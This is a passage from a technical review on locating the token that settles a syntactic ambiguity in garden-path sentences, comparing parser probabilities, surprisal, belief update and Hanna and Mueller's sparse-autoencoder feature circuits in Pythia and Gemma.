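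Rules that begin with their own category need extra care. For example, the noun phrase "the farmer's daughter's lamb" begins with a noun phrase that begins with another. Stolcke gives a two-rule grammar with S → a, of probability $p$, and S → S b, of probability $q = 1 - p$. If a parser stops predicting at the first repeated item, it computes the forward probability of S → • a as $p$, but the correct value is $p + qp + q^2p + \dots = 1$. If one reading relies on such rules more than the other, stopping early makes that reading look less likely than it is. Jelinek and Lafferty, like Stolcke, replace the infinite sum with a matrix inverse, $(I - P_L)^{-1}$, where $P_L$ holds the probabilities that one category begins with another.

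Jelinek and Lafferty's method needs grammars in which every rule produces either two categories or one word, so the four-part SC rule would have to be split. Stolcke's method accepts the rule unchanged. Both take time proportional to the cube of the sentence length. *A Fast Algorithm for Computing Prefix Probabilities* (Nowak and Cotterell, 2023) reduces the running time that comes from the number of categories. Its derivation assumes that the grammar puts no probability on trees that never end. That assumption also matters here, because if one reading leads into endless trees more often than the other, the sum over its finite completions is smaller than its forward probability suggests.

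### Checking a published garden-path grammar

In *A Probabilistic Earley Parser as a Psycholinguistic Model*, Hale (2001) applied Stolcke's algorithm to "the horse raced past the barn fell", the best-known MV/RR sentence. His small grammar has two noun-phrase rules. NP → DT NN, with probability 0.876, combines a determiner and a noun, and NP → NP VP, with probability 0.124, attaches a reduced relative clause. The probability that "raced" is the main verb stays at 0.876 from "raced" to "barn", for the same reason that the probability in the toy grammar stays at 0.8.

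Under the printed rules, the main-verb structure keeps some of its probability at "fell", although Hale writes that it loses all of it. The rule NP → NP VP can use any verb phrase, including "fell" alone, so "the barn fell" can be a noun phrase meaning roughly "the barn that fell". On that reading, the horse raced past the barn that fell, and "raced" is still the main verb. Calculated from these rules, the probability of the main-verb reading drops from 0.876 to 0.47 at "fell". At the full stop it is exactly one half, because the two parses use the same rules the same number of times.

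No English speaker accepts "the barn fell" as a noun phrase, so the rule is wrong. Hale took the analysis from the Penn Treebank, a collection of hand-parsed newspaper text that labels both "fell" and "raced past the barn" as VP. If only participle phrases could attach to nouns, "fell" would be decisive. His explanation of the garden path still holds with that change. But the mistake is easy to make even with a grammar of fourteen rules, which is a good reason to run the strict test instead of trusting one's sense of what the rules permit.

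### Where practical parsers mislead

Most people who want to annotate thousands of sentences won't write a grammar. They will use a treebank or an existing parser, neither of which provides the set $C_t$.

A treebank stores one parse per sentence, which its annotators chose after reading the whole sentence. *On the Challenges of Fully Incremental Neural Dependency Parsing* (2023) takes the parse of a prefix to be the part of the full parse that connects the prefix's words. For the sentence about the lamb, the full parse links "lamb" to "remained", so if we cut it after "lamb", the fragment has no link between "lamb" and "attacked". Someone who relies on that fragment will conclude at "lamb" that "the lamb" is not an object, although no one could know this before the next word, "remained". The fragment omits the object reading, which had probability 0.8 at that point in the toy grammar. The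 paper also allows a parser a delay of $k$ words, so that it builds the parse of the first six words only after reading word $6 + k$. With a delay of one, the parse up to "lamb" already depends on "remained".

Beam parsers keep only the few best competing analyses. With a beam of one, a parser for the toy grammar drops the subject reading at "attacked" and has no analysis left at "remained". Anyone who looks only at the surviving analyses will mark "attacked" as decisive and choose the wrong reading. *Incremental Natural Language Processing* (2018) describes a parser without a beam whose accuracy fell from 86% to 56% when it could not look ahead, because it often committed to a structure that the next words contradicted. A larger beam makes such failures rarer but, according to the same survey, can't eliminate them.

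The cutoff can also depend on things unrelated to the decision. The left-to-right parser in *Measuring efficiency in high-accuracy, broad-coverage statistical parsing* tightens its beam as more analyses reach the next word. At one setting, after 100 analyses have reached it, the parser keeps another only if it is at least a millionth as probable as the best, and after 1,000, only if it is at least a thousandth as probable. An ambiguity elsewhere in the sentence can therefore make the parser discard the reading of interest. *Robust Probabilistic Predictive Syntactic Processing* reports that a beam parser of this type was led down the garden path on some sentences, mostly because sparse training data had given it poor probabilities.

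A parser can get the final parse right after discarding most of its rivals, so good accuracy on whole sentences is weak evidence that the beam kept them. *Finding Syntax in Human Encephalography with Beam Search* (2018) uses a parser that compares analyses only when they have reached the same word, and keeps a small number of the best at each word. With a large enough beam, this parser beat a greedy one that scored 88.9 on a standard treebank test, but that test checks only the final parse. Timkey and colleagues instead examined the parses that survived at each word. They sorted these by hand into those that fit the initially preferred reading and those that fit the correct one, and repeated this for several beam widths. A reading that disappears only in narrow beams was lost to pruning. The grammar may still allow a reading that is missing at every width.

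A parser built for full sentences can also process a prefix if it is rerun on all the words so far after each new one. *The Road to Quality is Paved with Good Revisions* (2023) calls this restart-incremental. On the toy sentence it might well give the right position, with "object" as the output at "lamb" and "subject" at "remained". But the output is the most probable parse, so it changes when the probabilities cross, which can happen long before one of them reaches zero. It may also never change: in "when the girl attacked the lamb the girl remained", the output is "object" throughout, so no revision marks the third "the". A parser trained only on complete sentences may also be biased at "lamb", because it may treat "lamb" as the last word of the sentence, and "the lamb" can hardly be a subject if no verb follows. Zhou and colleagues reduce this problem by training a neural parser on sentences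 with the later words masked.

With a broad grammar, hardly any word settles the parse. Hale also tried a grammar made of all the rules in his treebank sample, with 532 rules for noun phrases and 120 for sentences, and many of these allowed further analyses of the same opening words. The Berkeley grammar, which Opedal and colleagues cite as an example of a learned grammar, has over a million rules. Under the strict definition, a single odd rule, perhaps from one badly annotated sentence, is enough to keep a reading open.

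A reasonable rule can have this effect. The comma in "After the politician signed the bill," proves that "the bill" is an object unless the grammar allows parentheticals such as "by then a year late", in which case the answer depends on the probabilities. Suppose that a clause with an object ends in a comma nine times in ten, that one noun phrase in a hundred has a parenthetical, and that the two readings start at 0.8 and 0.2 as before. After the comma, the object reading has weight $0.8 \times (0.99 \times 0.9 + 0.01) = 0.7208$ and the subject reading $0.2 \times 0.01 = 0.002$. The probability of "object" is about 0.997, so the comma counts as decisive with a tolerance of 0.01 but does not with 0.001 or under the strict definition. A full stop is safer because no parenthetical begins with one. Hanna and Mueller note that a full stop after "The guitarist knew the song" fits only the reading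 with "the song" as the object.

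## Surprisal and belief update as ways to find the decisive token

Annotating by hand is slow, and a broad grammar rarely rules out any reading, so one alternative is to use a language model to find the decisive token. If the words so far favour one reading and the next word rules it out, that word should be improbable, so its surprisal should be high. A peak in surprisal might therefore mark the decisive token.

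The idea comes from research on reading. Hale (2001) proposed that a word is hard to read to the extent that it eliminates parses. *Expectation-based syntactic comprehension* (Levy, 2008) proposes that the difficulty depends on how much the word changes the reader's beliefs about the sentence. *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (Yoshida, Isono and colleagues, 2026) shows how both proposals lead to surprisal. In Hale's version, surprisal is the negative logarithm of the fraction of the parses' total probability that remains after the word.

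Both proposals concern how much effort a word takes to process. Finding the word that settles a parse is a different task, and surprisal works poorly for it even in the toy grammar.

### The highest peak is at the wrong word

In "when the girl attacked the lamb remained", the object reading has a probability of 0.8 until "remained" reduces it to zero. The probability of "remained" is $0.2 \times 0.25 = 0.05$, so its surprisal is 4.32 bits. The table splits each word's surprisal into the part due to the change in the parse probabilities and the part due to the choice of word.

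| Token | Surprisal (bits) | From the change of parse | From the choice of word |
|---|---|---|---|
| girl | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| lamb | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| remained | 4.32 | 2.32 | 2 |
| "the" in place of "remained" | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0 |

"Lamb" has a higher surprisal than "remained", but it leaves the probability of the object reading at 0.8. Its surprisal is high only because the grammar has 64 nouns. With eight nouns, its surprisal would be 3 bits, lower than that of "remained", although the ambiguity would be the same.

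The last row is for the sentence that continues "the girl remained". Its third "the" is decisive because only the object reading allows it, but its probability is 0.8, so it has very little surprisal. A decisive token that confirms the favoured reading usually won't produce a peak, so a search for peaks could at best find decisive tokens in garden-path sentences.

Real text has many words like "lamb". Arehalli and colleagues give the example of "microbes" in "the newfound microbes were", a rare noun where a noun is expected. "Trying" in "girls trying to save up" is also improbable, but that is because it introduces a reduced relative clause.

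### Belief update and the rest of surprisal

The split in the table follows from Bayes' rule. Let $A$ be the answer to the decision. After word $t$, the probability of each answer is

$$p(A \mid w_{\le t}) = p(A \mid w_{<t}) \, \frac{p(w_t \mid A, w_{<t})}{p(w_t \mid w_{<t})} .$$

Taking logarithms, solving for the surprisal and averaging over the answers with their new probabilities gives

$$-\log p(w_t \mid w_{<t}) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(A \mid w_{\le t}) \,\|\, p(A \mid w_{<t})\big) + \mathbb{E}_{p(A \mid w_{\le t})}\big[-\log p(w_t \mid A, w_{<t})\big] .$$

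The first term is the belief update, computed as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The second is the surprisal the word would still have for someone who already knew the answer. For "remained", the terms are $\log_2(1/0.2) = 2.32$ and $\log_2 4 = 2$. For "lamb", they are 0 and 6.

The same equation holds with the whole parse tree in place of $A$. Zhou and colleagues credit that version to *Comprehension effort as the cost of inference* (Vigly, Qian and colleagues, 2025). Neither term can be negative, so the belief update for a surprising word can be anywhere from zero to the full surprisal. For example, "table" is much less likely than "cat" after "The dog chased the", but the structure is the same with either word.

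The size of the belief update depends on what the beliefs are about. If $A$ includes the words of the sentence as well as its structure, $A$ determines the next word, so the second term is zero and all of the surprisal is belief update, which is Levy's result. On that definition, "lamb" brings 6 bits of belief update, but all of them are about which noun it is.

A peak in the belief update about the parse is a better guide than a peak in surprisal, since words like "lamb" don't affect it. But it can still fall on an early cue. In "The defendant examined by the lawyer was unreliable", suppose that the main-verb reading has a probability of 0.9 after "examined", 0.02 after "by" and zero after "was" (the numbers are invented). The belief update is 3.12 bits at "by" and 0.03 bits at "was", so it peaks at "by" although "was" is the decisive token. This happens because belief update measures how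 far the probabilities move at a word, and the final move to certainty, which makes a token decisive, may be tiny.

### Comparing the same word in a control sentence

Ordinary language models don't output parse probabilities, so the two terms of the surprisal can't be measured separately. A control sentence can cancel the second term. In "when the girl attacked, the lamb remained", the comma has already settled the parse, so "remained" has only 2 bits of surprisal, all from the choice of verb. Subtracting these from the 4.32 bits in the ambiguous sentence leaves 2.32 bits, which is the belief update. "Lamb" has 6 bits in both sentences, so its difference is zero.

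Psycholinguists use the same subtraction for reading times, and it is much safer than looking for a raw peak. It is exact only if the word is equally probable in both sentences given the correct parse, which is only approximately true of real sentences. The words "who was", for instance, may change the probability a model assigns to the main verb for reasons unrelated to the ambiguity.

Arehalli and colleagues used LSTMs, an older kind of left-to-right network, to compare surprisal in ambiguous and unambiguous versions of sentences. For all three garden-path types, the disambiguating verb that annotators had marked was more surprising in the ambiguous version, and there was no such difference before it. But some of those verbs, such as "deserved", leave the other reading grammatically possible. The comparison shows where a model's expectations turn out wrong, but someone still has to check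 whether the sentence could be completed with the other reading.

The method also needs a control, and to write one we must first decide what the ambiguity is. The problem with early cues also remains. If we add "who was" to the sentence about the defendant, most of the difference will be at "by".

### Syntactic Belief Update

Zhou and colleagues compute the belief update directly, using a parser that assigns a probability to every possible tree. Their measure, Syntactic Belief Update, compares the distributions over trees before and after a word. The trees leave out word identity, so only changes in structure affect the measure.

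Both distributions have to cover the same set of trees. A parser that builds only the part of the tree seen so far wouldn't satisfy this, since each new word would add new trees. Zhou and colleagues instead give their parser the whole length of the sentence and blank out the words that are still to come. For "The old man the boat", in which "man" is the verb, the comparison at the second "the" uses these two inputs:

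- The old man ▢ ▢ ▢
- The old man the ▢ ▢

The last blank stands for the full stop. With the first input, most of the probability should go to trees in which "man" is a noun. With the second, it should shift to trees in which "man" is the main verb. The dashes in self-paced reading also show people how long the sentence is.

The parser is a fine-tuned version of RoBERTa, a model that, like BERT, draws on context from both sides. It produces dependency trees, in which every word except the root links to the word it depends on. Each possible link $e$ gets a positive score $\phi(e)$, and a tree's probability is

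$$p(T) = \frac{\prod_{e \in T} \phi(e)}{\sum_{T'} \prod_{e \in T'} \phi(e)} .$$

A ten-word sentence has a billion possible trees with a single root, but a theorem about graphs turns the sum over them into a determinant, which a computer can calculate quickly. Zhou and colleagues trained the parser on five English treebanks, with later words blanked out 90% of the time. It found the right head for 94% of words in full sentences and for 78% in full and partial sentences together. No parser could score perfectly on the partial sentences, because the right head often depends on the hidden words.

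For the size of the change, they use the Rényi divergence, with $q$ as the distribution before the word and $p$ as the one after it:

$$D_\alpha(p \,\|\, q) = \frac{1}{\alpha - 1} \log \sum_T p(T) \left(\frac{p(T)}{q(T)}\right)^{\alpha - 1} .$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 1, this becomes the KL divergence. Larger values give more weight to changes among the most probable trees. When a word completely settles a single decision, $\alpha$ makes no difference, so "remained" gets $\log_2(1/0.2) = 2.32$ bits at any value. The choice of $\alpha$ matters for whole trees because other attachments stay open.

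Zhou and colleagues compared Syntactic Belief Update with two kinds of surprisal by using each to predict the SAP reading times, totalled over the disambiguating word and the two words after it. One was ordinary surprisal from a RoBERTa model retrained to predict the next word. The other was Arehalli and colleagues' syntactic surprisal, which uses supertags. A supertag is a label for how a word combines with its neighbours. "Gathered", for instance, has one supertag in "The squirrels gathered near the tree" and another in "The squirrels gathered a few acorns". If $q$ and $p$ are the supertag probabilities before and after the word appears, syntactic surprisal is $-\log \sum_x p(x)\,q(x)$. Zhou and colleagues object that this formula doesn't give zero when the probabilities stay the same. For example, the two readings at "lamb" have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 both before and after the word,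 and applying the formula to them gives $-\log_2(0.64 + 0.04) = 0.56$ bits.

| | Syntactic Belief Update | Supertag surprisal | Ordinary surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of difficulty (NP/S, then NP/Z, then MV/RR) | correct | NP/S easiest, the other two not separated | MV/RR predicted to be about as easy as NP/S |
| Size of the slowdowns | too small | too small | too small |
| Correlation with the slowdowns of all items | highest | middle | lowest |
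| Which items are harder within one type | weak | weak, but usually the best | weak |

These results come from regressions fitted to the garden-path sentences. When the regressions were fitted to ordinary sentences instead, all three measures predicted smaller slowdowns, and their predictions correlated less well with the human ones. Syntactic Belief Update still got the order of the slowdowns right and came closest to their size. Larger values of $\alpha$ also brought the predictions closer to the human slowdowns.

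The evidence for the measure is weaker than the first row suggests. There are only three types, so a random ordering would be correct one time in six. Within a type, the measure has no advantage. Zhou and colleagues point out that the structures before and after the critical word are nearly identical within a type, which leaves little difference to measure. They also report that results from another common style of dependency tree often did not match the human pattern.

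The predicted slowdowns may be too small partly because of the parser. In a preliminary check, the distribution after the disambiguating verb was shifted towards the correct tree, and the predictions for NP/S and MV/RR were no longer too small. But that check used a regression fitted directly to the slowdowns, so it doesn't show that data from ordinary reading would predict them.

The benchmark's annotators marked the critical region in advance, and Zhou and colleagues measured the size of the change inside it, so this work does not find the decisive word. They did not test whether the measure peaks at the marked word when applied to the whole sentence. Even if it did, the peak could reflect an early cue or a change in an unrelated attachment, because the measure covers the whole tree.

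The same parser could serve this purpose better if one added up the probability of all trees that link "lamb" to "attacked" as its object, and tracked that sum from word to word. The sum would never reach exactly zero, since every link has a positive score, so only the graded definition with a tolerance could apply. The blanks also show the parser how long the sentence is, which a causal language model can't see. If only one word and a full stop remain after "When the girl attacked the lamb", there is no room for a main clause with its own subject, and the parser could settle the parse before "remained" appears.

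### Why language models are less surprised than readers

Language-model surprisal usually predicts the direction of a garden-path effect correctly, but not its size. For MV/RR sentences, GPT-2 assigns the disambiguating region about 4 bits more surprisal than in the control. In ordinary sentences, each additional bit is associated with roughly 2 ms more reading time. Timkey and colleagues multiply these figures to predict a slowdown of 8 ms, but readers slow down by over 300 ms. At that rate, a 300 ms slowdown would require 150 more bits, so the region would have to be about $10^{45}$ times less probable than in the control.

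Arehalli and colleagues suspected in 2022 that language models give too little weight to syntax, so they gave syntactic surprisal its own weight in the regression. Syntactic surprisal predicted an effect about 3 ms larger than ordinary surprisal did at the disambiguating verb of MV/RR sentences. Using both added less than 1 ms more. The predicted effects were still too small by an order of magnitude.

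Another possibility is that language models consider more parses at once than people do. A reader who has dropped the correct parse should find "remained" very surprising, while the word should have lower surprisal for a model that still gives that parse some probability. Timkey and colleagues tested this in 2026 with recurrent neural network grammars, which predict the next word from an explicit parse of the words so far. Using 20 trained models, they averaged the predictions over the best $k$ parses and varied $k$ from 1 to 1,000.

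Keeping fewer parses increased the predicted effect, which was largest with 2 to 10 parses. With only one, the effect was smallest, because that parse was usually so poor that the verb was just as surprising in the control. The prediction fell far short of the human slowdown at every setting. Keeping many parses best predicted reading times in ordinary sentences, so no fixed limit on the number of parses fits both kinds of sentence.

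Their most informative test removed the correct parse, kept only the parses with the initially preferred reading, and recalculated the surprisal of the disambiguating word. In the toy grammar this surprisal would be infinite, because "remained" is impossible on the object reading. In the trained models it was still much too low to account for the slowdown, because the models gave a fair amount of probability to a word that their own parse made ungrammatical. If a model treats an impossible word as only somewhat unlikely, the surprisal peak at the decisive token will be modest, and a rare noun's surprisal can easily exceed it.

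Timkey and colleagues take the result to mean that readers do something extra, such as going back to repair the parse. Their eye-tracking study, also from 2026, supports this. When readers moved on from the disambiguating word to the next one, surprisal largely explained how long they had spent on it. But none of the 409 ways of estimating surprisal in the study explained how often readers looked back or how long they then reread, so a poor choice of model is unlikely to explain the failure.

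Yoshida and colleagues argue that the probabilities could still be the problem. They fine-tuned GPT-2 so that its surprisal would predict the SAP reading times, then tested it on garden-path sentences with different ambiguous verbs and critical words. The fine-tuned models reproduced the human slowdowns on those sentences and predicted reading times in ordinary text better than before. Training on one garden-path type also helped with the others. It is therefore possible for a language model's surprisal to match the slowdowns.

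It is unclear whether people's expectations resemble the retrained model's, because that model learned its probabilities from the slowdowns it was supposed to explain. If retraining can close any gap, it is hard to see what result would count against surprisal theory. Yoshida and colleagues raise this problem themselves. The eye-tracking results are harder to reconcile with their explanation, because the original models already do well when readers move forward. The retrained model is also less practical for locating decisive tokens, because its peaks would partly reproduce the places where people slow down, and those are often a word late.

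The shortfall matters less here than it does for a theory of reading, because it concerns how many milliseconds of reading time correspond to each bit of surprisal. Comparing a word with its control only requires the difference in surprisal to appear at the right word.

### How tokenizers move surprisal between words

Most tokenizers attach a space to the front of the next word, so the token for "mat" doesn't show whether the word ends there. Oh and Schuler (2024), in *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound*, compare "I was a mat in France" with "I was a matron in France". GPT-2 splits "matron" into "mat" and "ron", so the first sentence doesn't look odd until "in" appears where "ron" was likely. Some of the surprisal that should count toward "mat" is therefore counted toward "in".

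If one multiplies token probabilities to get word probabilities, the results can even add up to more than 1. For a model that was certain of "mat" and then certain of "ron", both "mat" and "matron" would have a probability of 1. Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, derive the same correction as Oh and Schuler:

$$p(w \mid c) = p(\text{tokens of } w \mid c) \; \frac{P(\text{a new word starts next} \mid c, w)}{P(\text{a new word starts next} \mid c)} .$$

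Here $c$ is the text before the word, and "a new word starts next" means that the next token begins with a space or the text ends. The correction assigns the evidence that a word has ended to that word instead of the following one. *On the Proper Treatment of Tokenization in Psycholinguistics* (2024) instead defines surprisal for any stretch of characters, so a researcher can specify whether a word includes the space before it or the space after it.

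NP/Z sentences are a bad case because a comma could appear in place of the space. Suppose that nine in ten object clauses in the toy grammar end in a comma. After "when the girl attacked the lamb", the probability that no comma follows is $0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.28$. The 4.32 bits at "remained" then consist of 1.84 bits for the missing comma and 2.49 bits for the verb (the 0.01 difference is due to rounding). The correction moves the 1.84 bits to "lamb".

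Oh and Schuler found this pattern in GPT-2, which assigns a high probability to a comma in that position. After the correction, the disambiguating verb had lower surprisal in the ambiguous sentences, and the predicted slowdown on the two following words shrank. The shortfall for NP/Z is therefore somewhat larger than earlier studies reported. The correction matters less for ordinary text. Oh and Schuler found that it made surprisal a slightly worse predictor of reading times, while Pimentel and Meister found small improvements on average. Oh and Schuler suspect that the results differ because the two regressions controlled for different things.

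The correction is right for comparisons with people. In self-paced reading, "lamb" appears without a comma, so the reader already knows that none is coming. With the numbers above, that alone reduces the probability of the object reading from 0.8 to 0.29 before "remained" appears. The model receives this information only at "remained", because that token's leading space shows that there is no comma. A feature measured at "lamb" therefore can't reflect the missing comma, even though the corrected surprisal counts it there. For a feature study, the annotation should follow the tokens as the model receives them, so the decisive token is still "remained".

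## Features behind "After the politician signed the bill": Hanna and Mueller's study

Hanna and Mueller give a model the prompt "After the politician signed the bill", which stops just before the decisive token, "was", and look for the features that make the model favour a comma or "was" as the next token. They released the study in December 2024 and published it in April 2025 at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference. They study Pythia-70m, which has six layers and 70 million parameters, and Gemma-2-2b, which has over 2 billion parameters. Both are causal language models with publicly available sparse autoencoders. Most of the detailed results are for Pythia.

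### Three verbs for every sentence

The sentences are edited from Arehalli and colleagues' 72 garden-path sentences, 24 of each type. For each one, Hanna and Mueller wrote two more versions that differ only in the verb.

| Type | Ambiguous prompt | Verb for the initially preferred reading | Verb for the other reading | Next tokens compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NP/Z | After the politician signed the bill | rejected | arrived | comma, "was" |
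| NP/S | The guitarist knew the song | wrote | said | full stop, "was" |
| MV/RR | The woman brought the mail | moved | shown | full stop, "was" |

The NP/S verbs don't settle the parse under the strict definition. "The guitarist wrote the song was finished" is acceptable to many speakers, and "said" can take an object, as in "said the words". "Rejected" and "arrived" come much closer to settling it.

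Both replacement verbs moved Pythia's predictions in the expected direction for all three types. With the ambiguous verb, Pythia preferred the comma for NP/Z and the full stop for MV/RR, but "was" for NP/S. Gemma had the same preferences.

With "arrived", Pythia's preference for the comma fell only to about zero, even though "the bill" cannot be the object of "arrived". Hanna and Mueller note that writers normally put a comma after such a verb, and that the models prefer "was" once the comma is there. After prompts like "The woman shown the mail", Pythia's most probable next token was "to", which doesn't clearly separate the readings, so Hanna and Mueller left MV/RR out of the main feature analysis.

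The NP/S preference is weaker evidence than it looks because it is measured by comparing "was" with a full stop. Gemma gives the full stop a probability of only about 5 in a million after the NP/S prompts, but the object reading also allows "by heart", "and" and many other continuations. A model can therefore give "was" a higher probability than the full stop and still favour the object reading. Hanna and Mueller acknowledge that two single tokens are a rough measure, but report that larger sets of tokens gave the same results in early trials.

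### Scoring a feature by its effect on the prediction

Let $m$ be the probability of the comma minus the probability of "was". A feature's *indirect effect* is the change in $m$ when an experimenter sets that feature to zero and lets the model finish its computation. Measuring this exactly would take a separate run for every feature, and Pythia has several large autoencoders per layer.

Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. Backpropagation, the method that computes gradients during training, gives the slope of $m$ with respect to each feature's activation $a$. Multiplying this slope by the size of the change, $a$, gives the estimate $a \cdot \partial m / \partial a$.

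The estimate can be badly wrong when the slope is not constant. Suppose $m$ rises by 0.3 as a feature's activation goes from 0 to 1, and any further increase has no effect. If the activation is 2, setting it to zero lowers $m$ by 0.3. But the slope at 2 is zero, so attribution patching estimates an effect of zero.

Hanna and Mueller therefore use a version with *integrated gradients*, which averages the slope over several points between the actual activation $a$ and a baseline $a'$:

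$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}} = (a - a') \cdot \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=0}^{K} \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{a' + \frac{k}{K}(a - a')} .$$

Their baseline is zero and $K$ is 10. In the example, about half the points have a slope of 0.3 and the rest have a slope of zero, so the estimate is about $2 \times 0.15 = 0.3$, which is correct. (The printed sum has eleven terms but divides by ten, so it overstates a constant slope by a tenth.)

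The signs in the results are the reverse of those this formula gives, so a positive score means the feature favours "was" and a negative score means it favours the comma or full stop.

Hanna and Mueller edited the sentences to have equal numbers of tokens, with the same kind of token at each position, so they could average a feature's score at one position over many sentences. For Pythia, they kept features with a score above 0.1 in absolute value and feature-to-feature connections with a score above 0.001. For Gemma, they raised the feature threshold to 0.12 to keep the number of features manageable. The features and connections they kept form a *circuit*, the part of the model that is supposed to account for the behaviour.

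### What the features respond to

Pythia's circuits have 65 features for NP/Z and 155 for NP/S. Hanna and Mueller labelled all of them by hand, mainly by looking at the passages in a large text collection that activated each feature most strongly. They found that language models labelled the features poorly because they tended to describe words and meanings rather than grammatical patterns.

Most of the features are word detectors in the embeddings (the model's initial representation of each token) or the first two layers, and each fires on one particular word. Some fire on nouns or past-tense verbs in general. The features with grammatical labels are mostly in the later layers, and a number of features had no clear interpretation. These four, numbered by layer and position in the autoencoder, are the ones that they describe in detail:

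| Feature | Label | A passage on which it fires |
|---|---|---|
| 0/8234 | the word "the" | the variant commonly in use |
| 4/14907 | ends of subordinate clauses | after years of watching youtube videos on that topic, |
| 3/835 | subjects of clauses inside a sentence | would determine if a complaint has merit |
| 4/8505 | object nouns and nouns in prepositional phrases | He left the hotel shortly after midnight |

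Hanna and Mueller report that feature 4/14907 fires wherever a subordinate clause could end, given only the words so far. They say it precisely distinguishes the two NP/Z readings, since the clause ends at "bill" on the object reading and at "signed" on the subject reading. But the clause could end at "signed" whichever reading turns out to be right, so firing there doesn't separate the two. Firing at "bill" favours the object reading, because on the subject reading the clause has already ended.

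The label may also be too specific. "After years of watching youtube videos on that topic" is a prepositional phrase, not a subordinate clause. A comma follows it, as in their other example, so "a comma is likely next" would describe both passages. This matters because the score measures the feature's effect on the probability of a comma.

Feature 3/835 fires on subjects such as "a complaint" in "if a complaint has merit", where "if" has already introduced a clause. In the other published example, "how" introduces the clause. "The guitarist knew the song" has no such word, so the examples don't show whether the feature can detect a subject without one.

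Feature 4/8505 covers more than objects. Hanna and Mueller suggest that it may correspond to the accusative case, which in many languages marks both objects and nouns after some prepositions. If so, it could also fire on "bill" in "After the politician arrived with the bill", where "bill" follows a preposition and is not the object of "arrived". For the NP/Z decision, the feature's activation is at best evidence that the noun is not a subject.

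### How much of the preference the circuits reproduce

To check a circuit, Hanna and Mueller compare its output with that of the full model. *Faithfulness* is the average over sentences of

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)} ,$$

where $M$ is the full model, $C$ is the model with every feature outside the circuit set to zero, and $\varnothing$ is the model with all features set to zero. For this calculation, $m$ is a difference in logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities. A circuit that reproduces the full model's preference exactly has a faithfulness of 1.

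| Model | Type | Features in the circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | NP/Z | 65 | 3.48 |
| Pythia-70m | NP/S | 155 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-2b | NP/Z | 182 | 0.23 |
| Gemma-2-2b | NP/S | 179 | 0.07 |

None of the four is close to 1, even though the calculation keeps all features from the earliest layers, whether or not they passed the threshold. Pythia's NP/S circuit recovers only a fifth of the difference, about what earlier work found for subject-verb agreement. Its NP/Z circuit overshoots, and Hanna and Mueller suspect it lacks many of the features that favour the comma.

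The average of 3.48 may also depend on a few sentences. If the full model's preference is close to the preference with all features at zero, the denominator is close to zero and the ratio can be huge. With 24 sentences, one ratio of about 60 would produce that average even if the other 23 were all 1.

With a lower threshold, the NP/Z value moved slowly and unevenly towards 1. Getting close to 1 would take many hundreds of features in Pythia and more than a thousand in Gemma, too many to label by hand. Hanna and Mueller therefore don't claim to have described the whole mechanism. The circuits are evidence that certain features matter, but a feature's absence from them is weak evidence that the model doesn't use it. The connections between features are also untested, so we don't know whether one feature depends on another to fire or suppresses another.

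### Turning the features on and off

A high score is only an estimate, so Hanna and Mueller also changed the features directly. They *clamped* groups of features, which means fixing their activations at a chosen value while the model runs. For the NP/Z prompts, they tried to make Pythia prefer "was":

- At "bill", they set the subject detectors to 2.0 and the object detectors to 0.
- At "signed", they set the detectors for clause ends to 2.0, and at "bill" they set them to 0.

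This reversed Pythia's preference for the comma. For the NP/S prompts, Hanna and Mueller set the subject detectors to 0 and the object detectors to 2.0 at the final noun, and turned off features for verbs that take a clause. Pythia then preferred the full stop to "was". Clamping equal numbers of randomly chosen features made almost no difference in either case.

The directions of these changes are good evidence that the labels capture something about what the features do to the output. The random control is not very demanding, because Hanna and Mueller chose the grammatical features from a set selected for its influence on this same preference. Those features should have more effect than random ones, whatever they respond to. High-scoring word detectors would have been a harder control. The value 2.0 is also high compared with the grammatical features' average activation on these prompts,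 which was between 0.27 and 0.41.

For Gemma they used 100 instead of 2.0, because its autoencoders have much larger activations. The NP/Z preference reversed again. For NP/S, the probability of the full stop rose from about 5 in a million to 0.4%, while that of "was" fell to one in a billion. The full stop was now more probable than "was", but together they had less than half a percent of the probability. Hanna and Mueller think it likely that other continuations had become more probable than either.

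Hanna and Mueller repeated the Pythia experiment on the SAP benchmark, and both preferences reversed again. They give the benchmark's size as 7,952 NP/Z sentences and 7,948 NP/S sentences, but it has only 24 items of each type. Its 2,000 readers each saw four sentences per condition, so sentences in each condition were shown about 8,000 times, and both totals are multiples of four. The file they used probably has one row for each time a reader saw a sentence. Each item would then appear about 330 times, which would explain why the error bars are too small to see.

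If that is right, the repetition does not test thousands of new sentences. It may not include any new ones, because the original 72 come from the same benchmark. It does show that the clamping works on the unedited sentences, which have different lengths.

Clamping can't show which word turned a feature on. A feature could fire on every noun after "the" and make a comma more likely. Many of the passages it fires on would contain objects, and setting it to zero at "bill" would lower the probability of the comma. It would therefore pass the clamping test even though it doesn't distinguish objects from subjects.

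### Features for both readings at once

Hanna and Mueller also tested whether the model represents both readings of an ambiguous prompt at the same time. They measured the activations of the interpretable features from layers 3 to 5 on the ambiguous prompts. More than half of the features for each reading were active, in both NP/Z and NP/S sentences, and they conclude that the model does represent both readings at once.

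This result follows partly from how they selected the features. The score multiplies a feature's activation by a slope, so a feature that stays at zero scores zero and can't enter the circuit. Every feature in the circuit must therefore have fired on at least some of the ambiguous prompts. The more informative result is that the circuits contain features for both readings, which is reasonable at "bill", where both are still possible.

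A second method gave a similar answer. A *probe* is a small separate network that predicts some property from a model's states. Hanna and Mueller's probes take the states at the verb and the final noun, $\mathbf{h}_1$ and $\mathbf{h}_2$, and compute

$$P(r) \propto \exp\big(\mathbf{e}_r \cdot \mathrm{MLP}([\mathbf{h}_1, \mathbf{h}_2]) + b_r\big)$$

for each possible relation $r$: the noun depends on the verb (as an object does), the verb depends on the noun, or there is no link. MLP stands for a small feed-forward network, and training on hand-parsed newspaper text sets its weights along with $\mathbf{e}_r$ and $b_r$.

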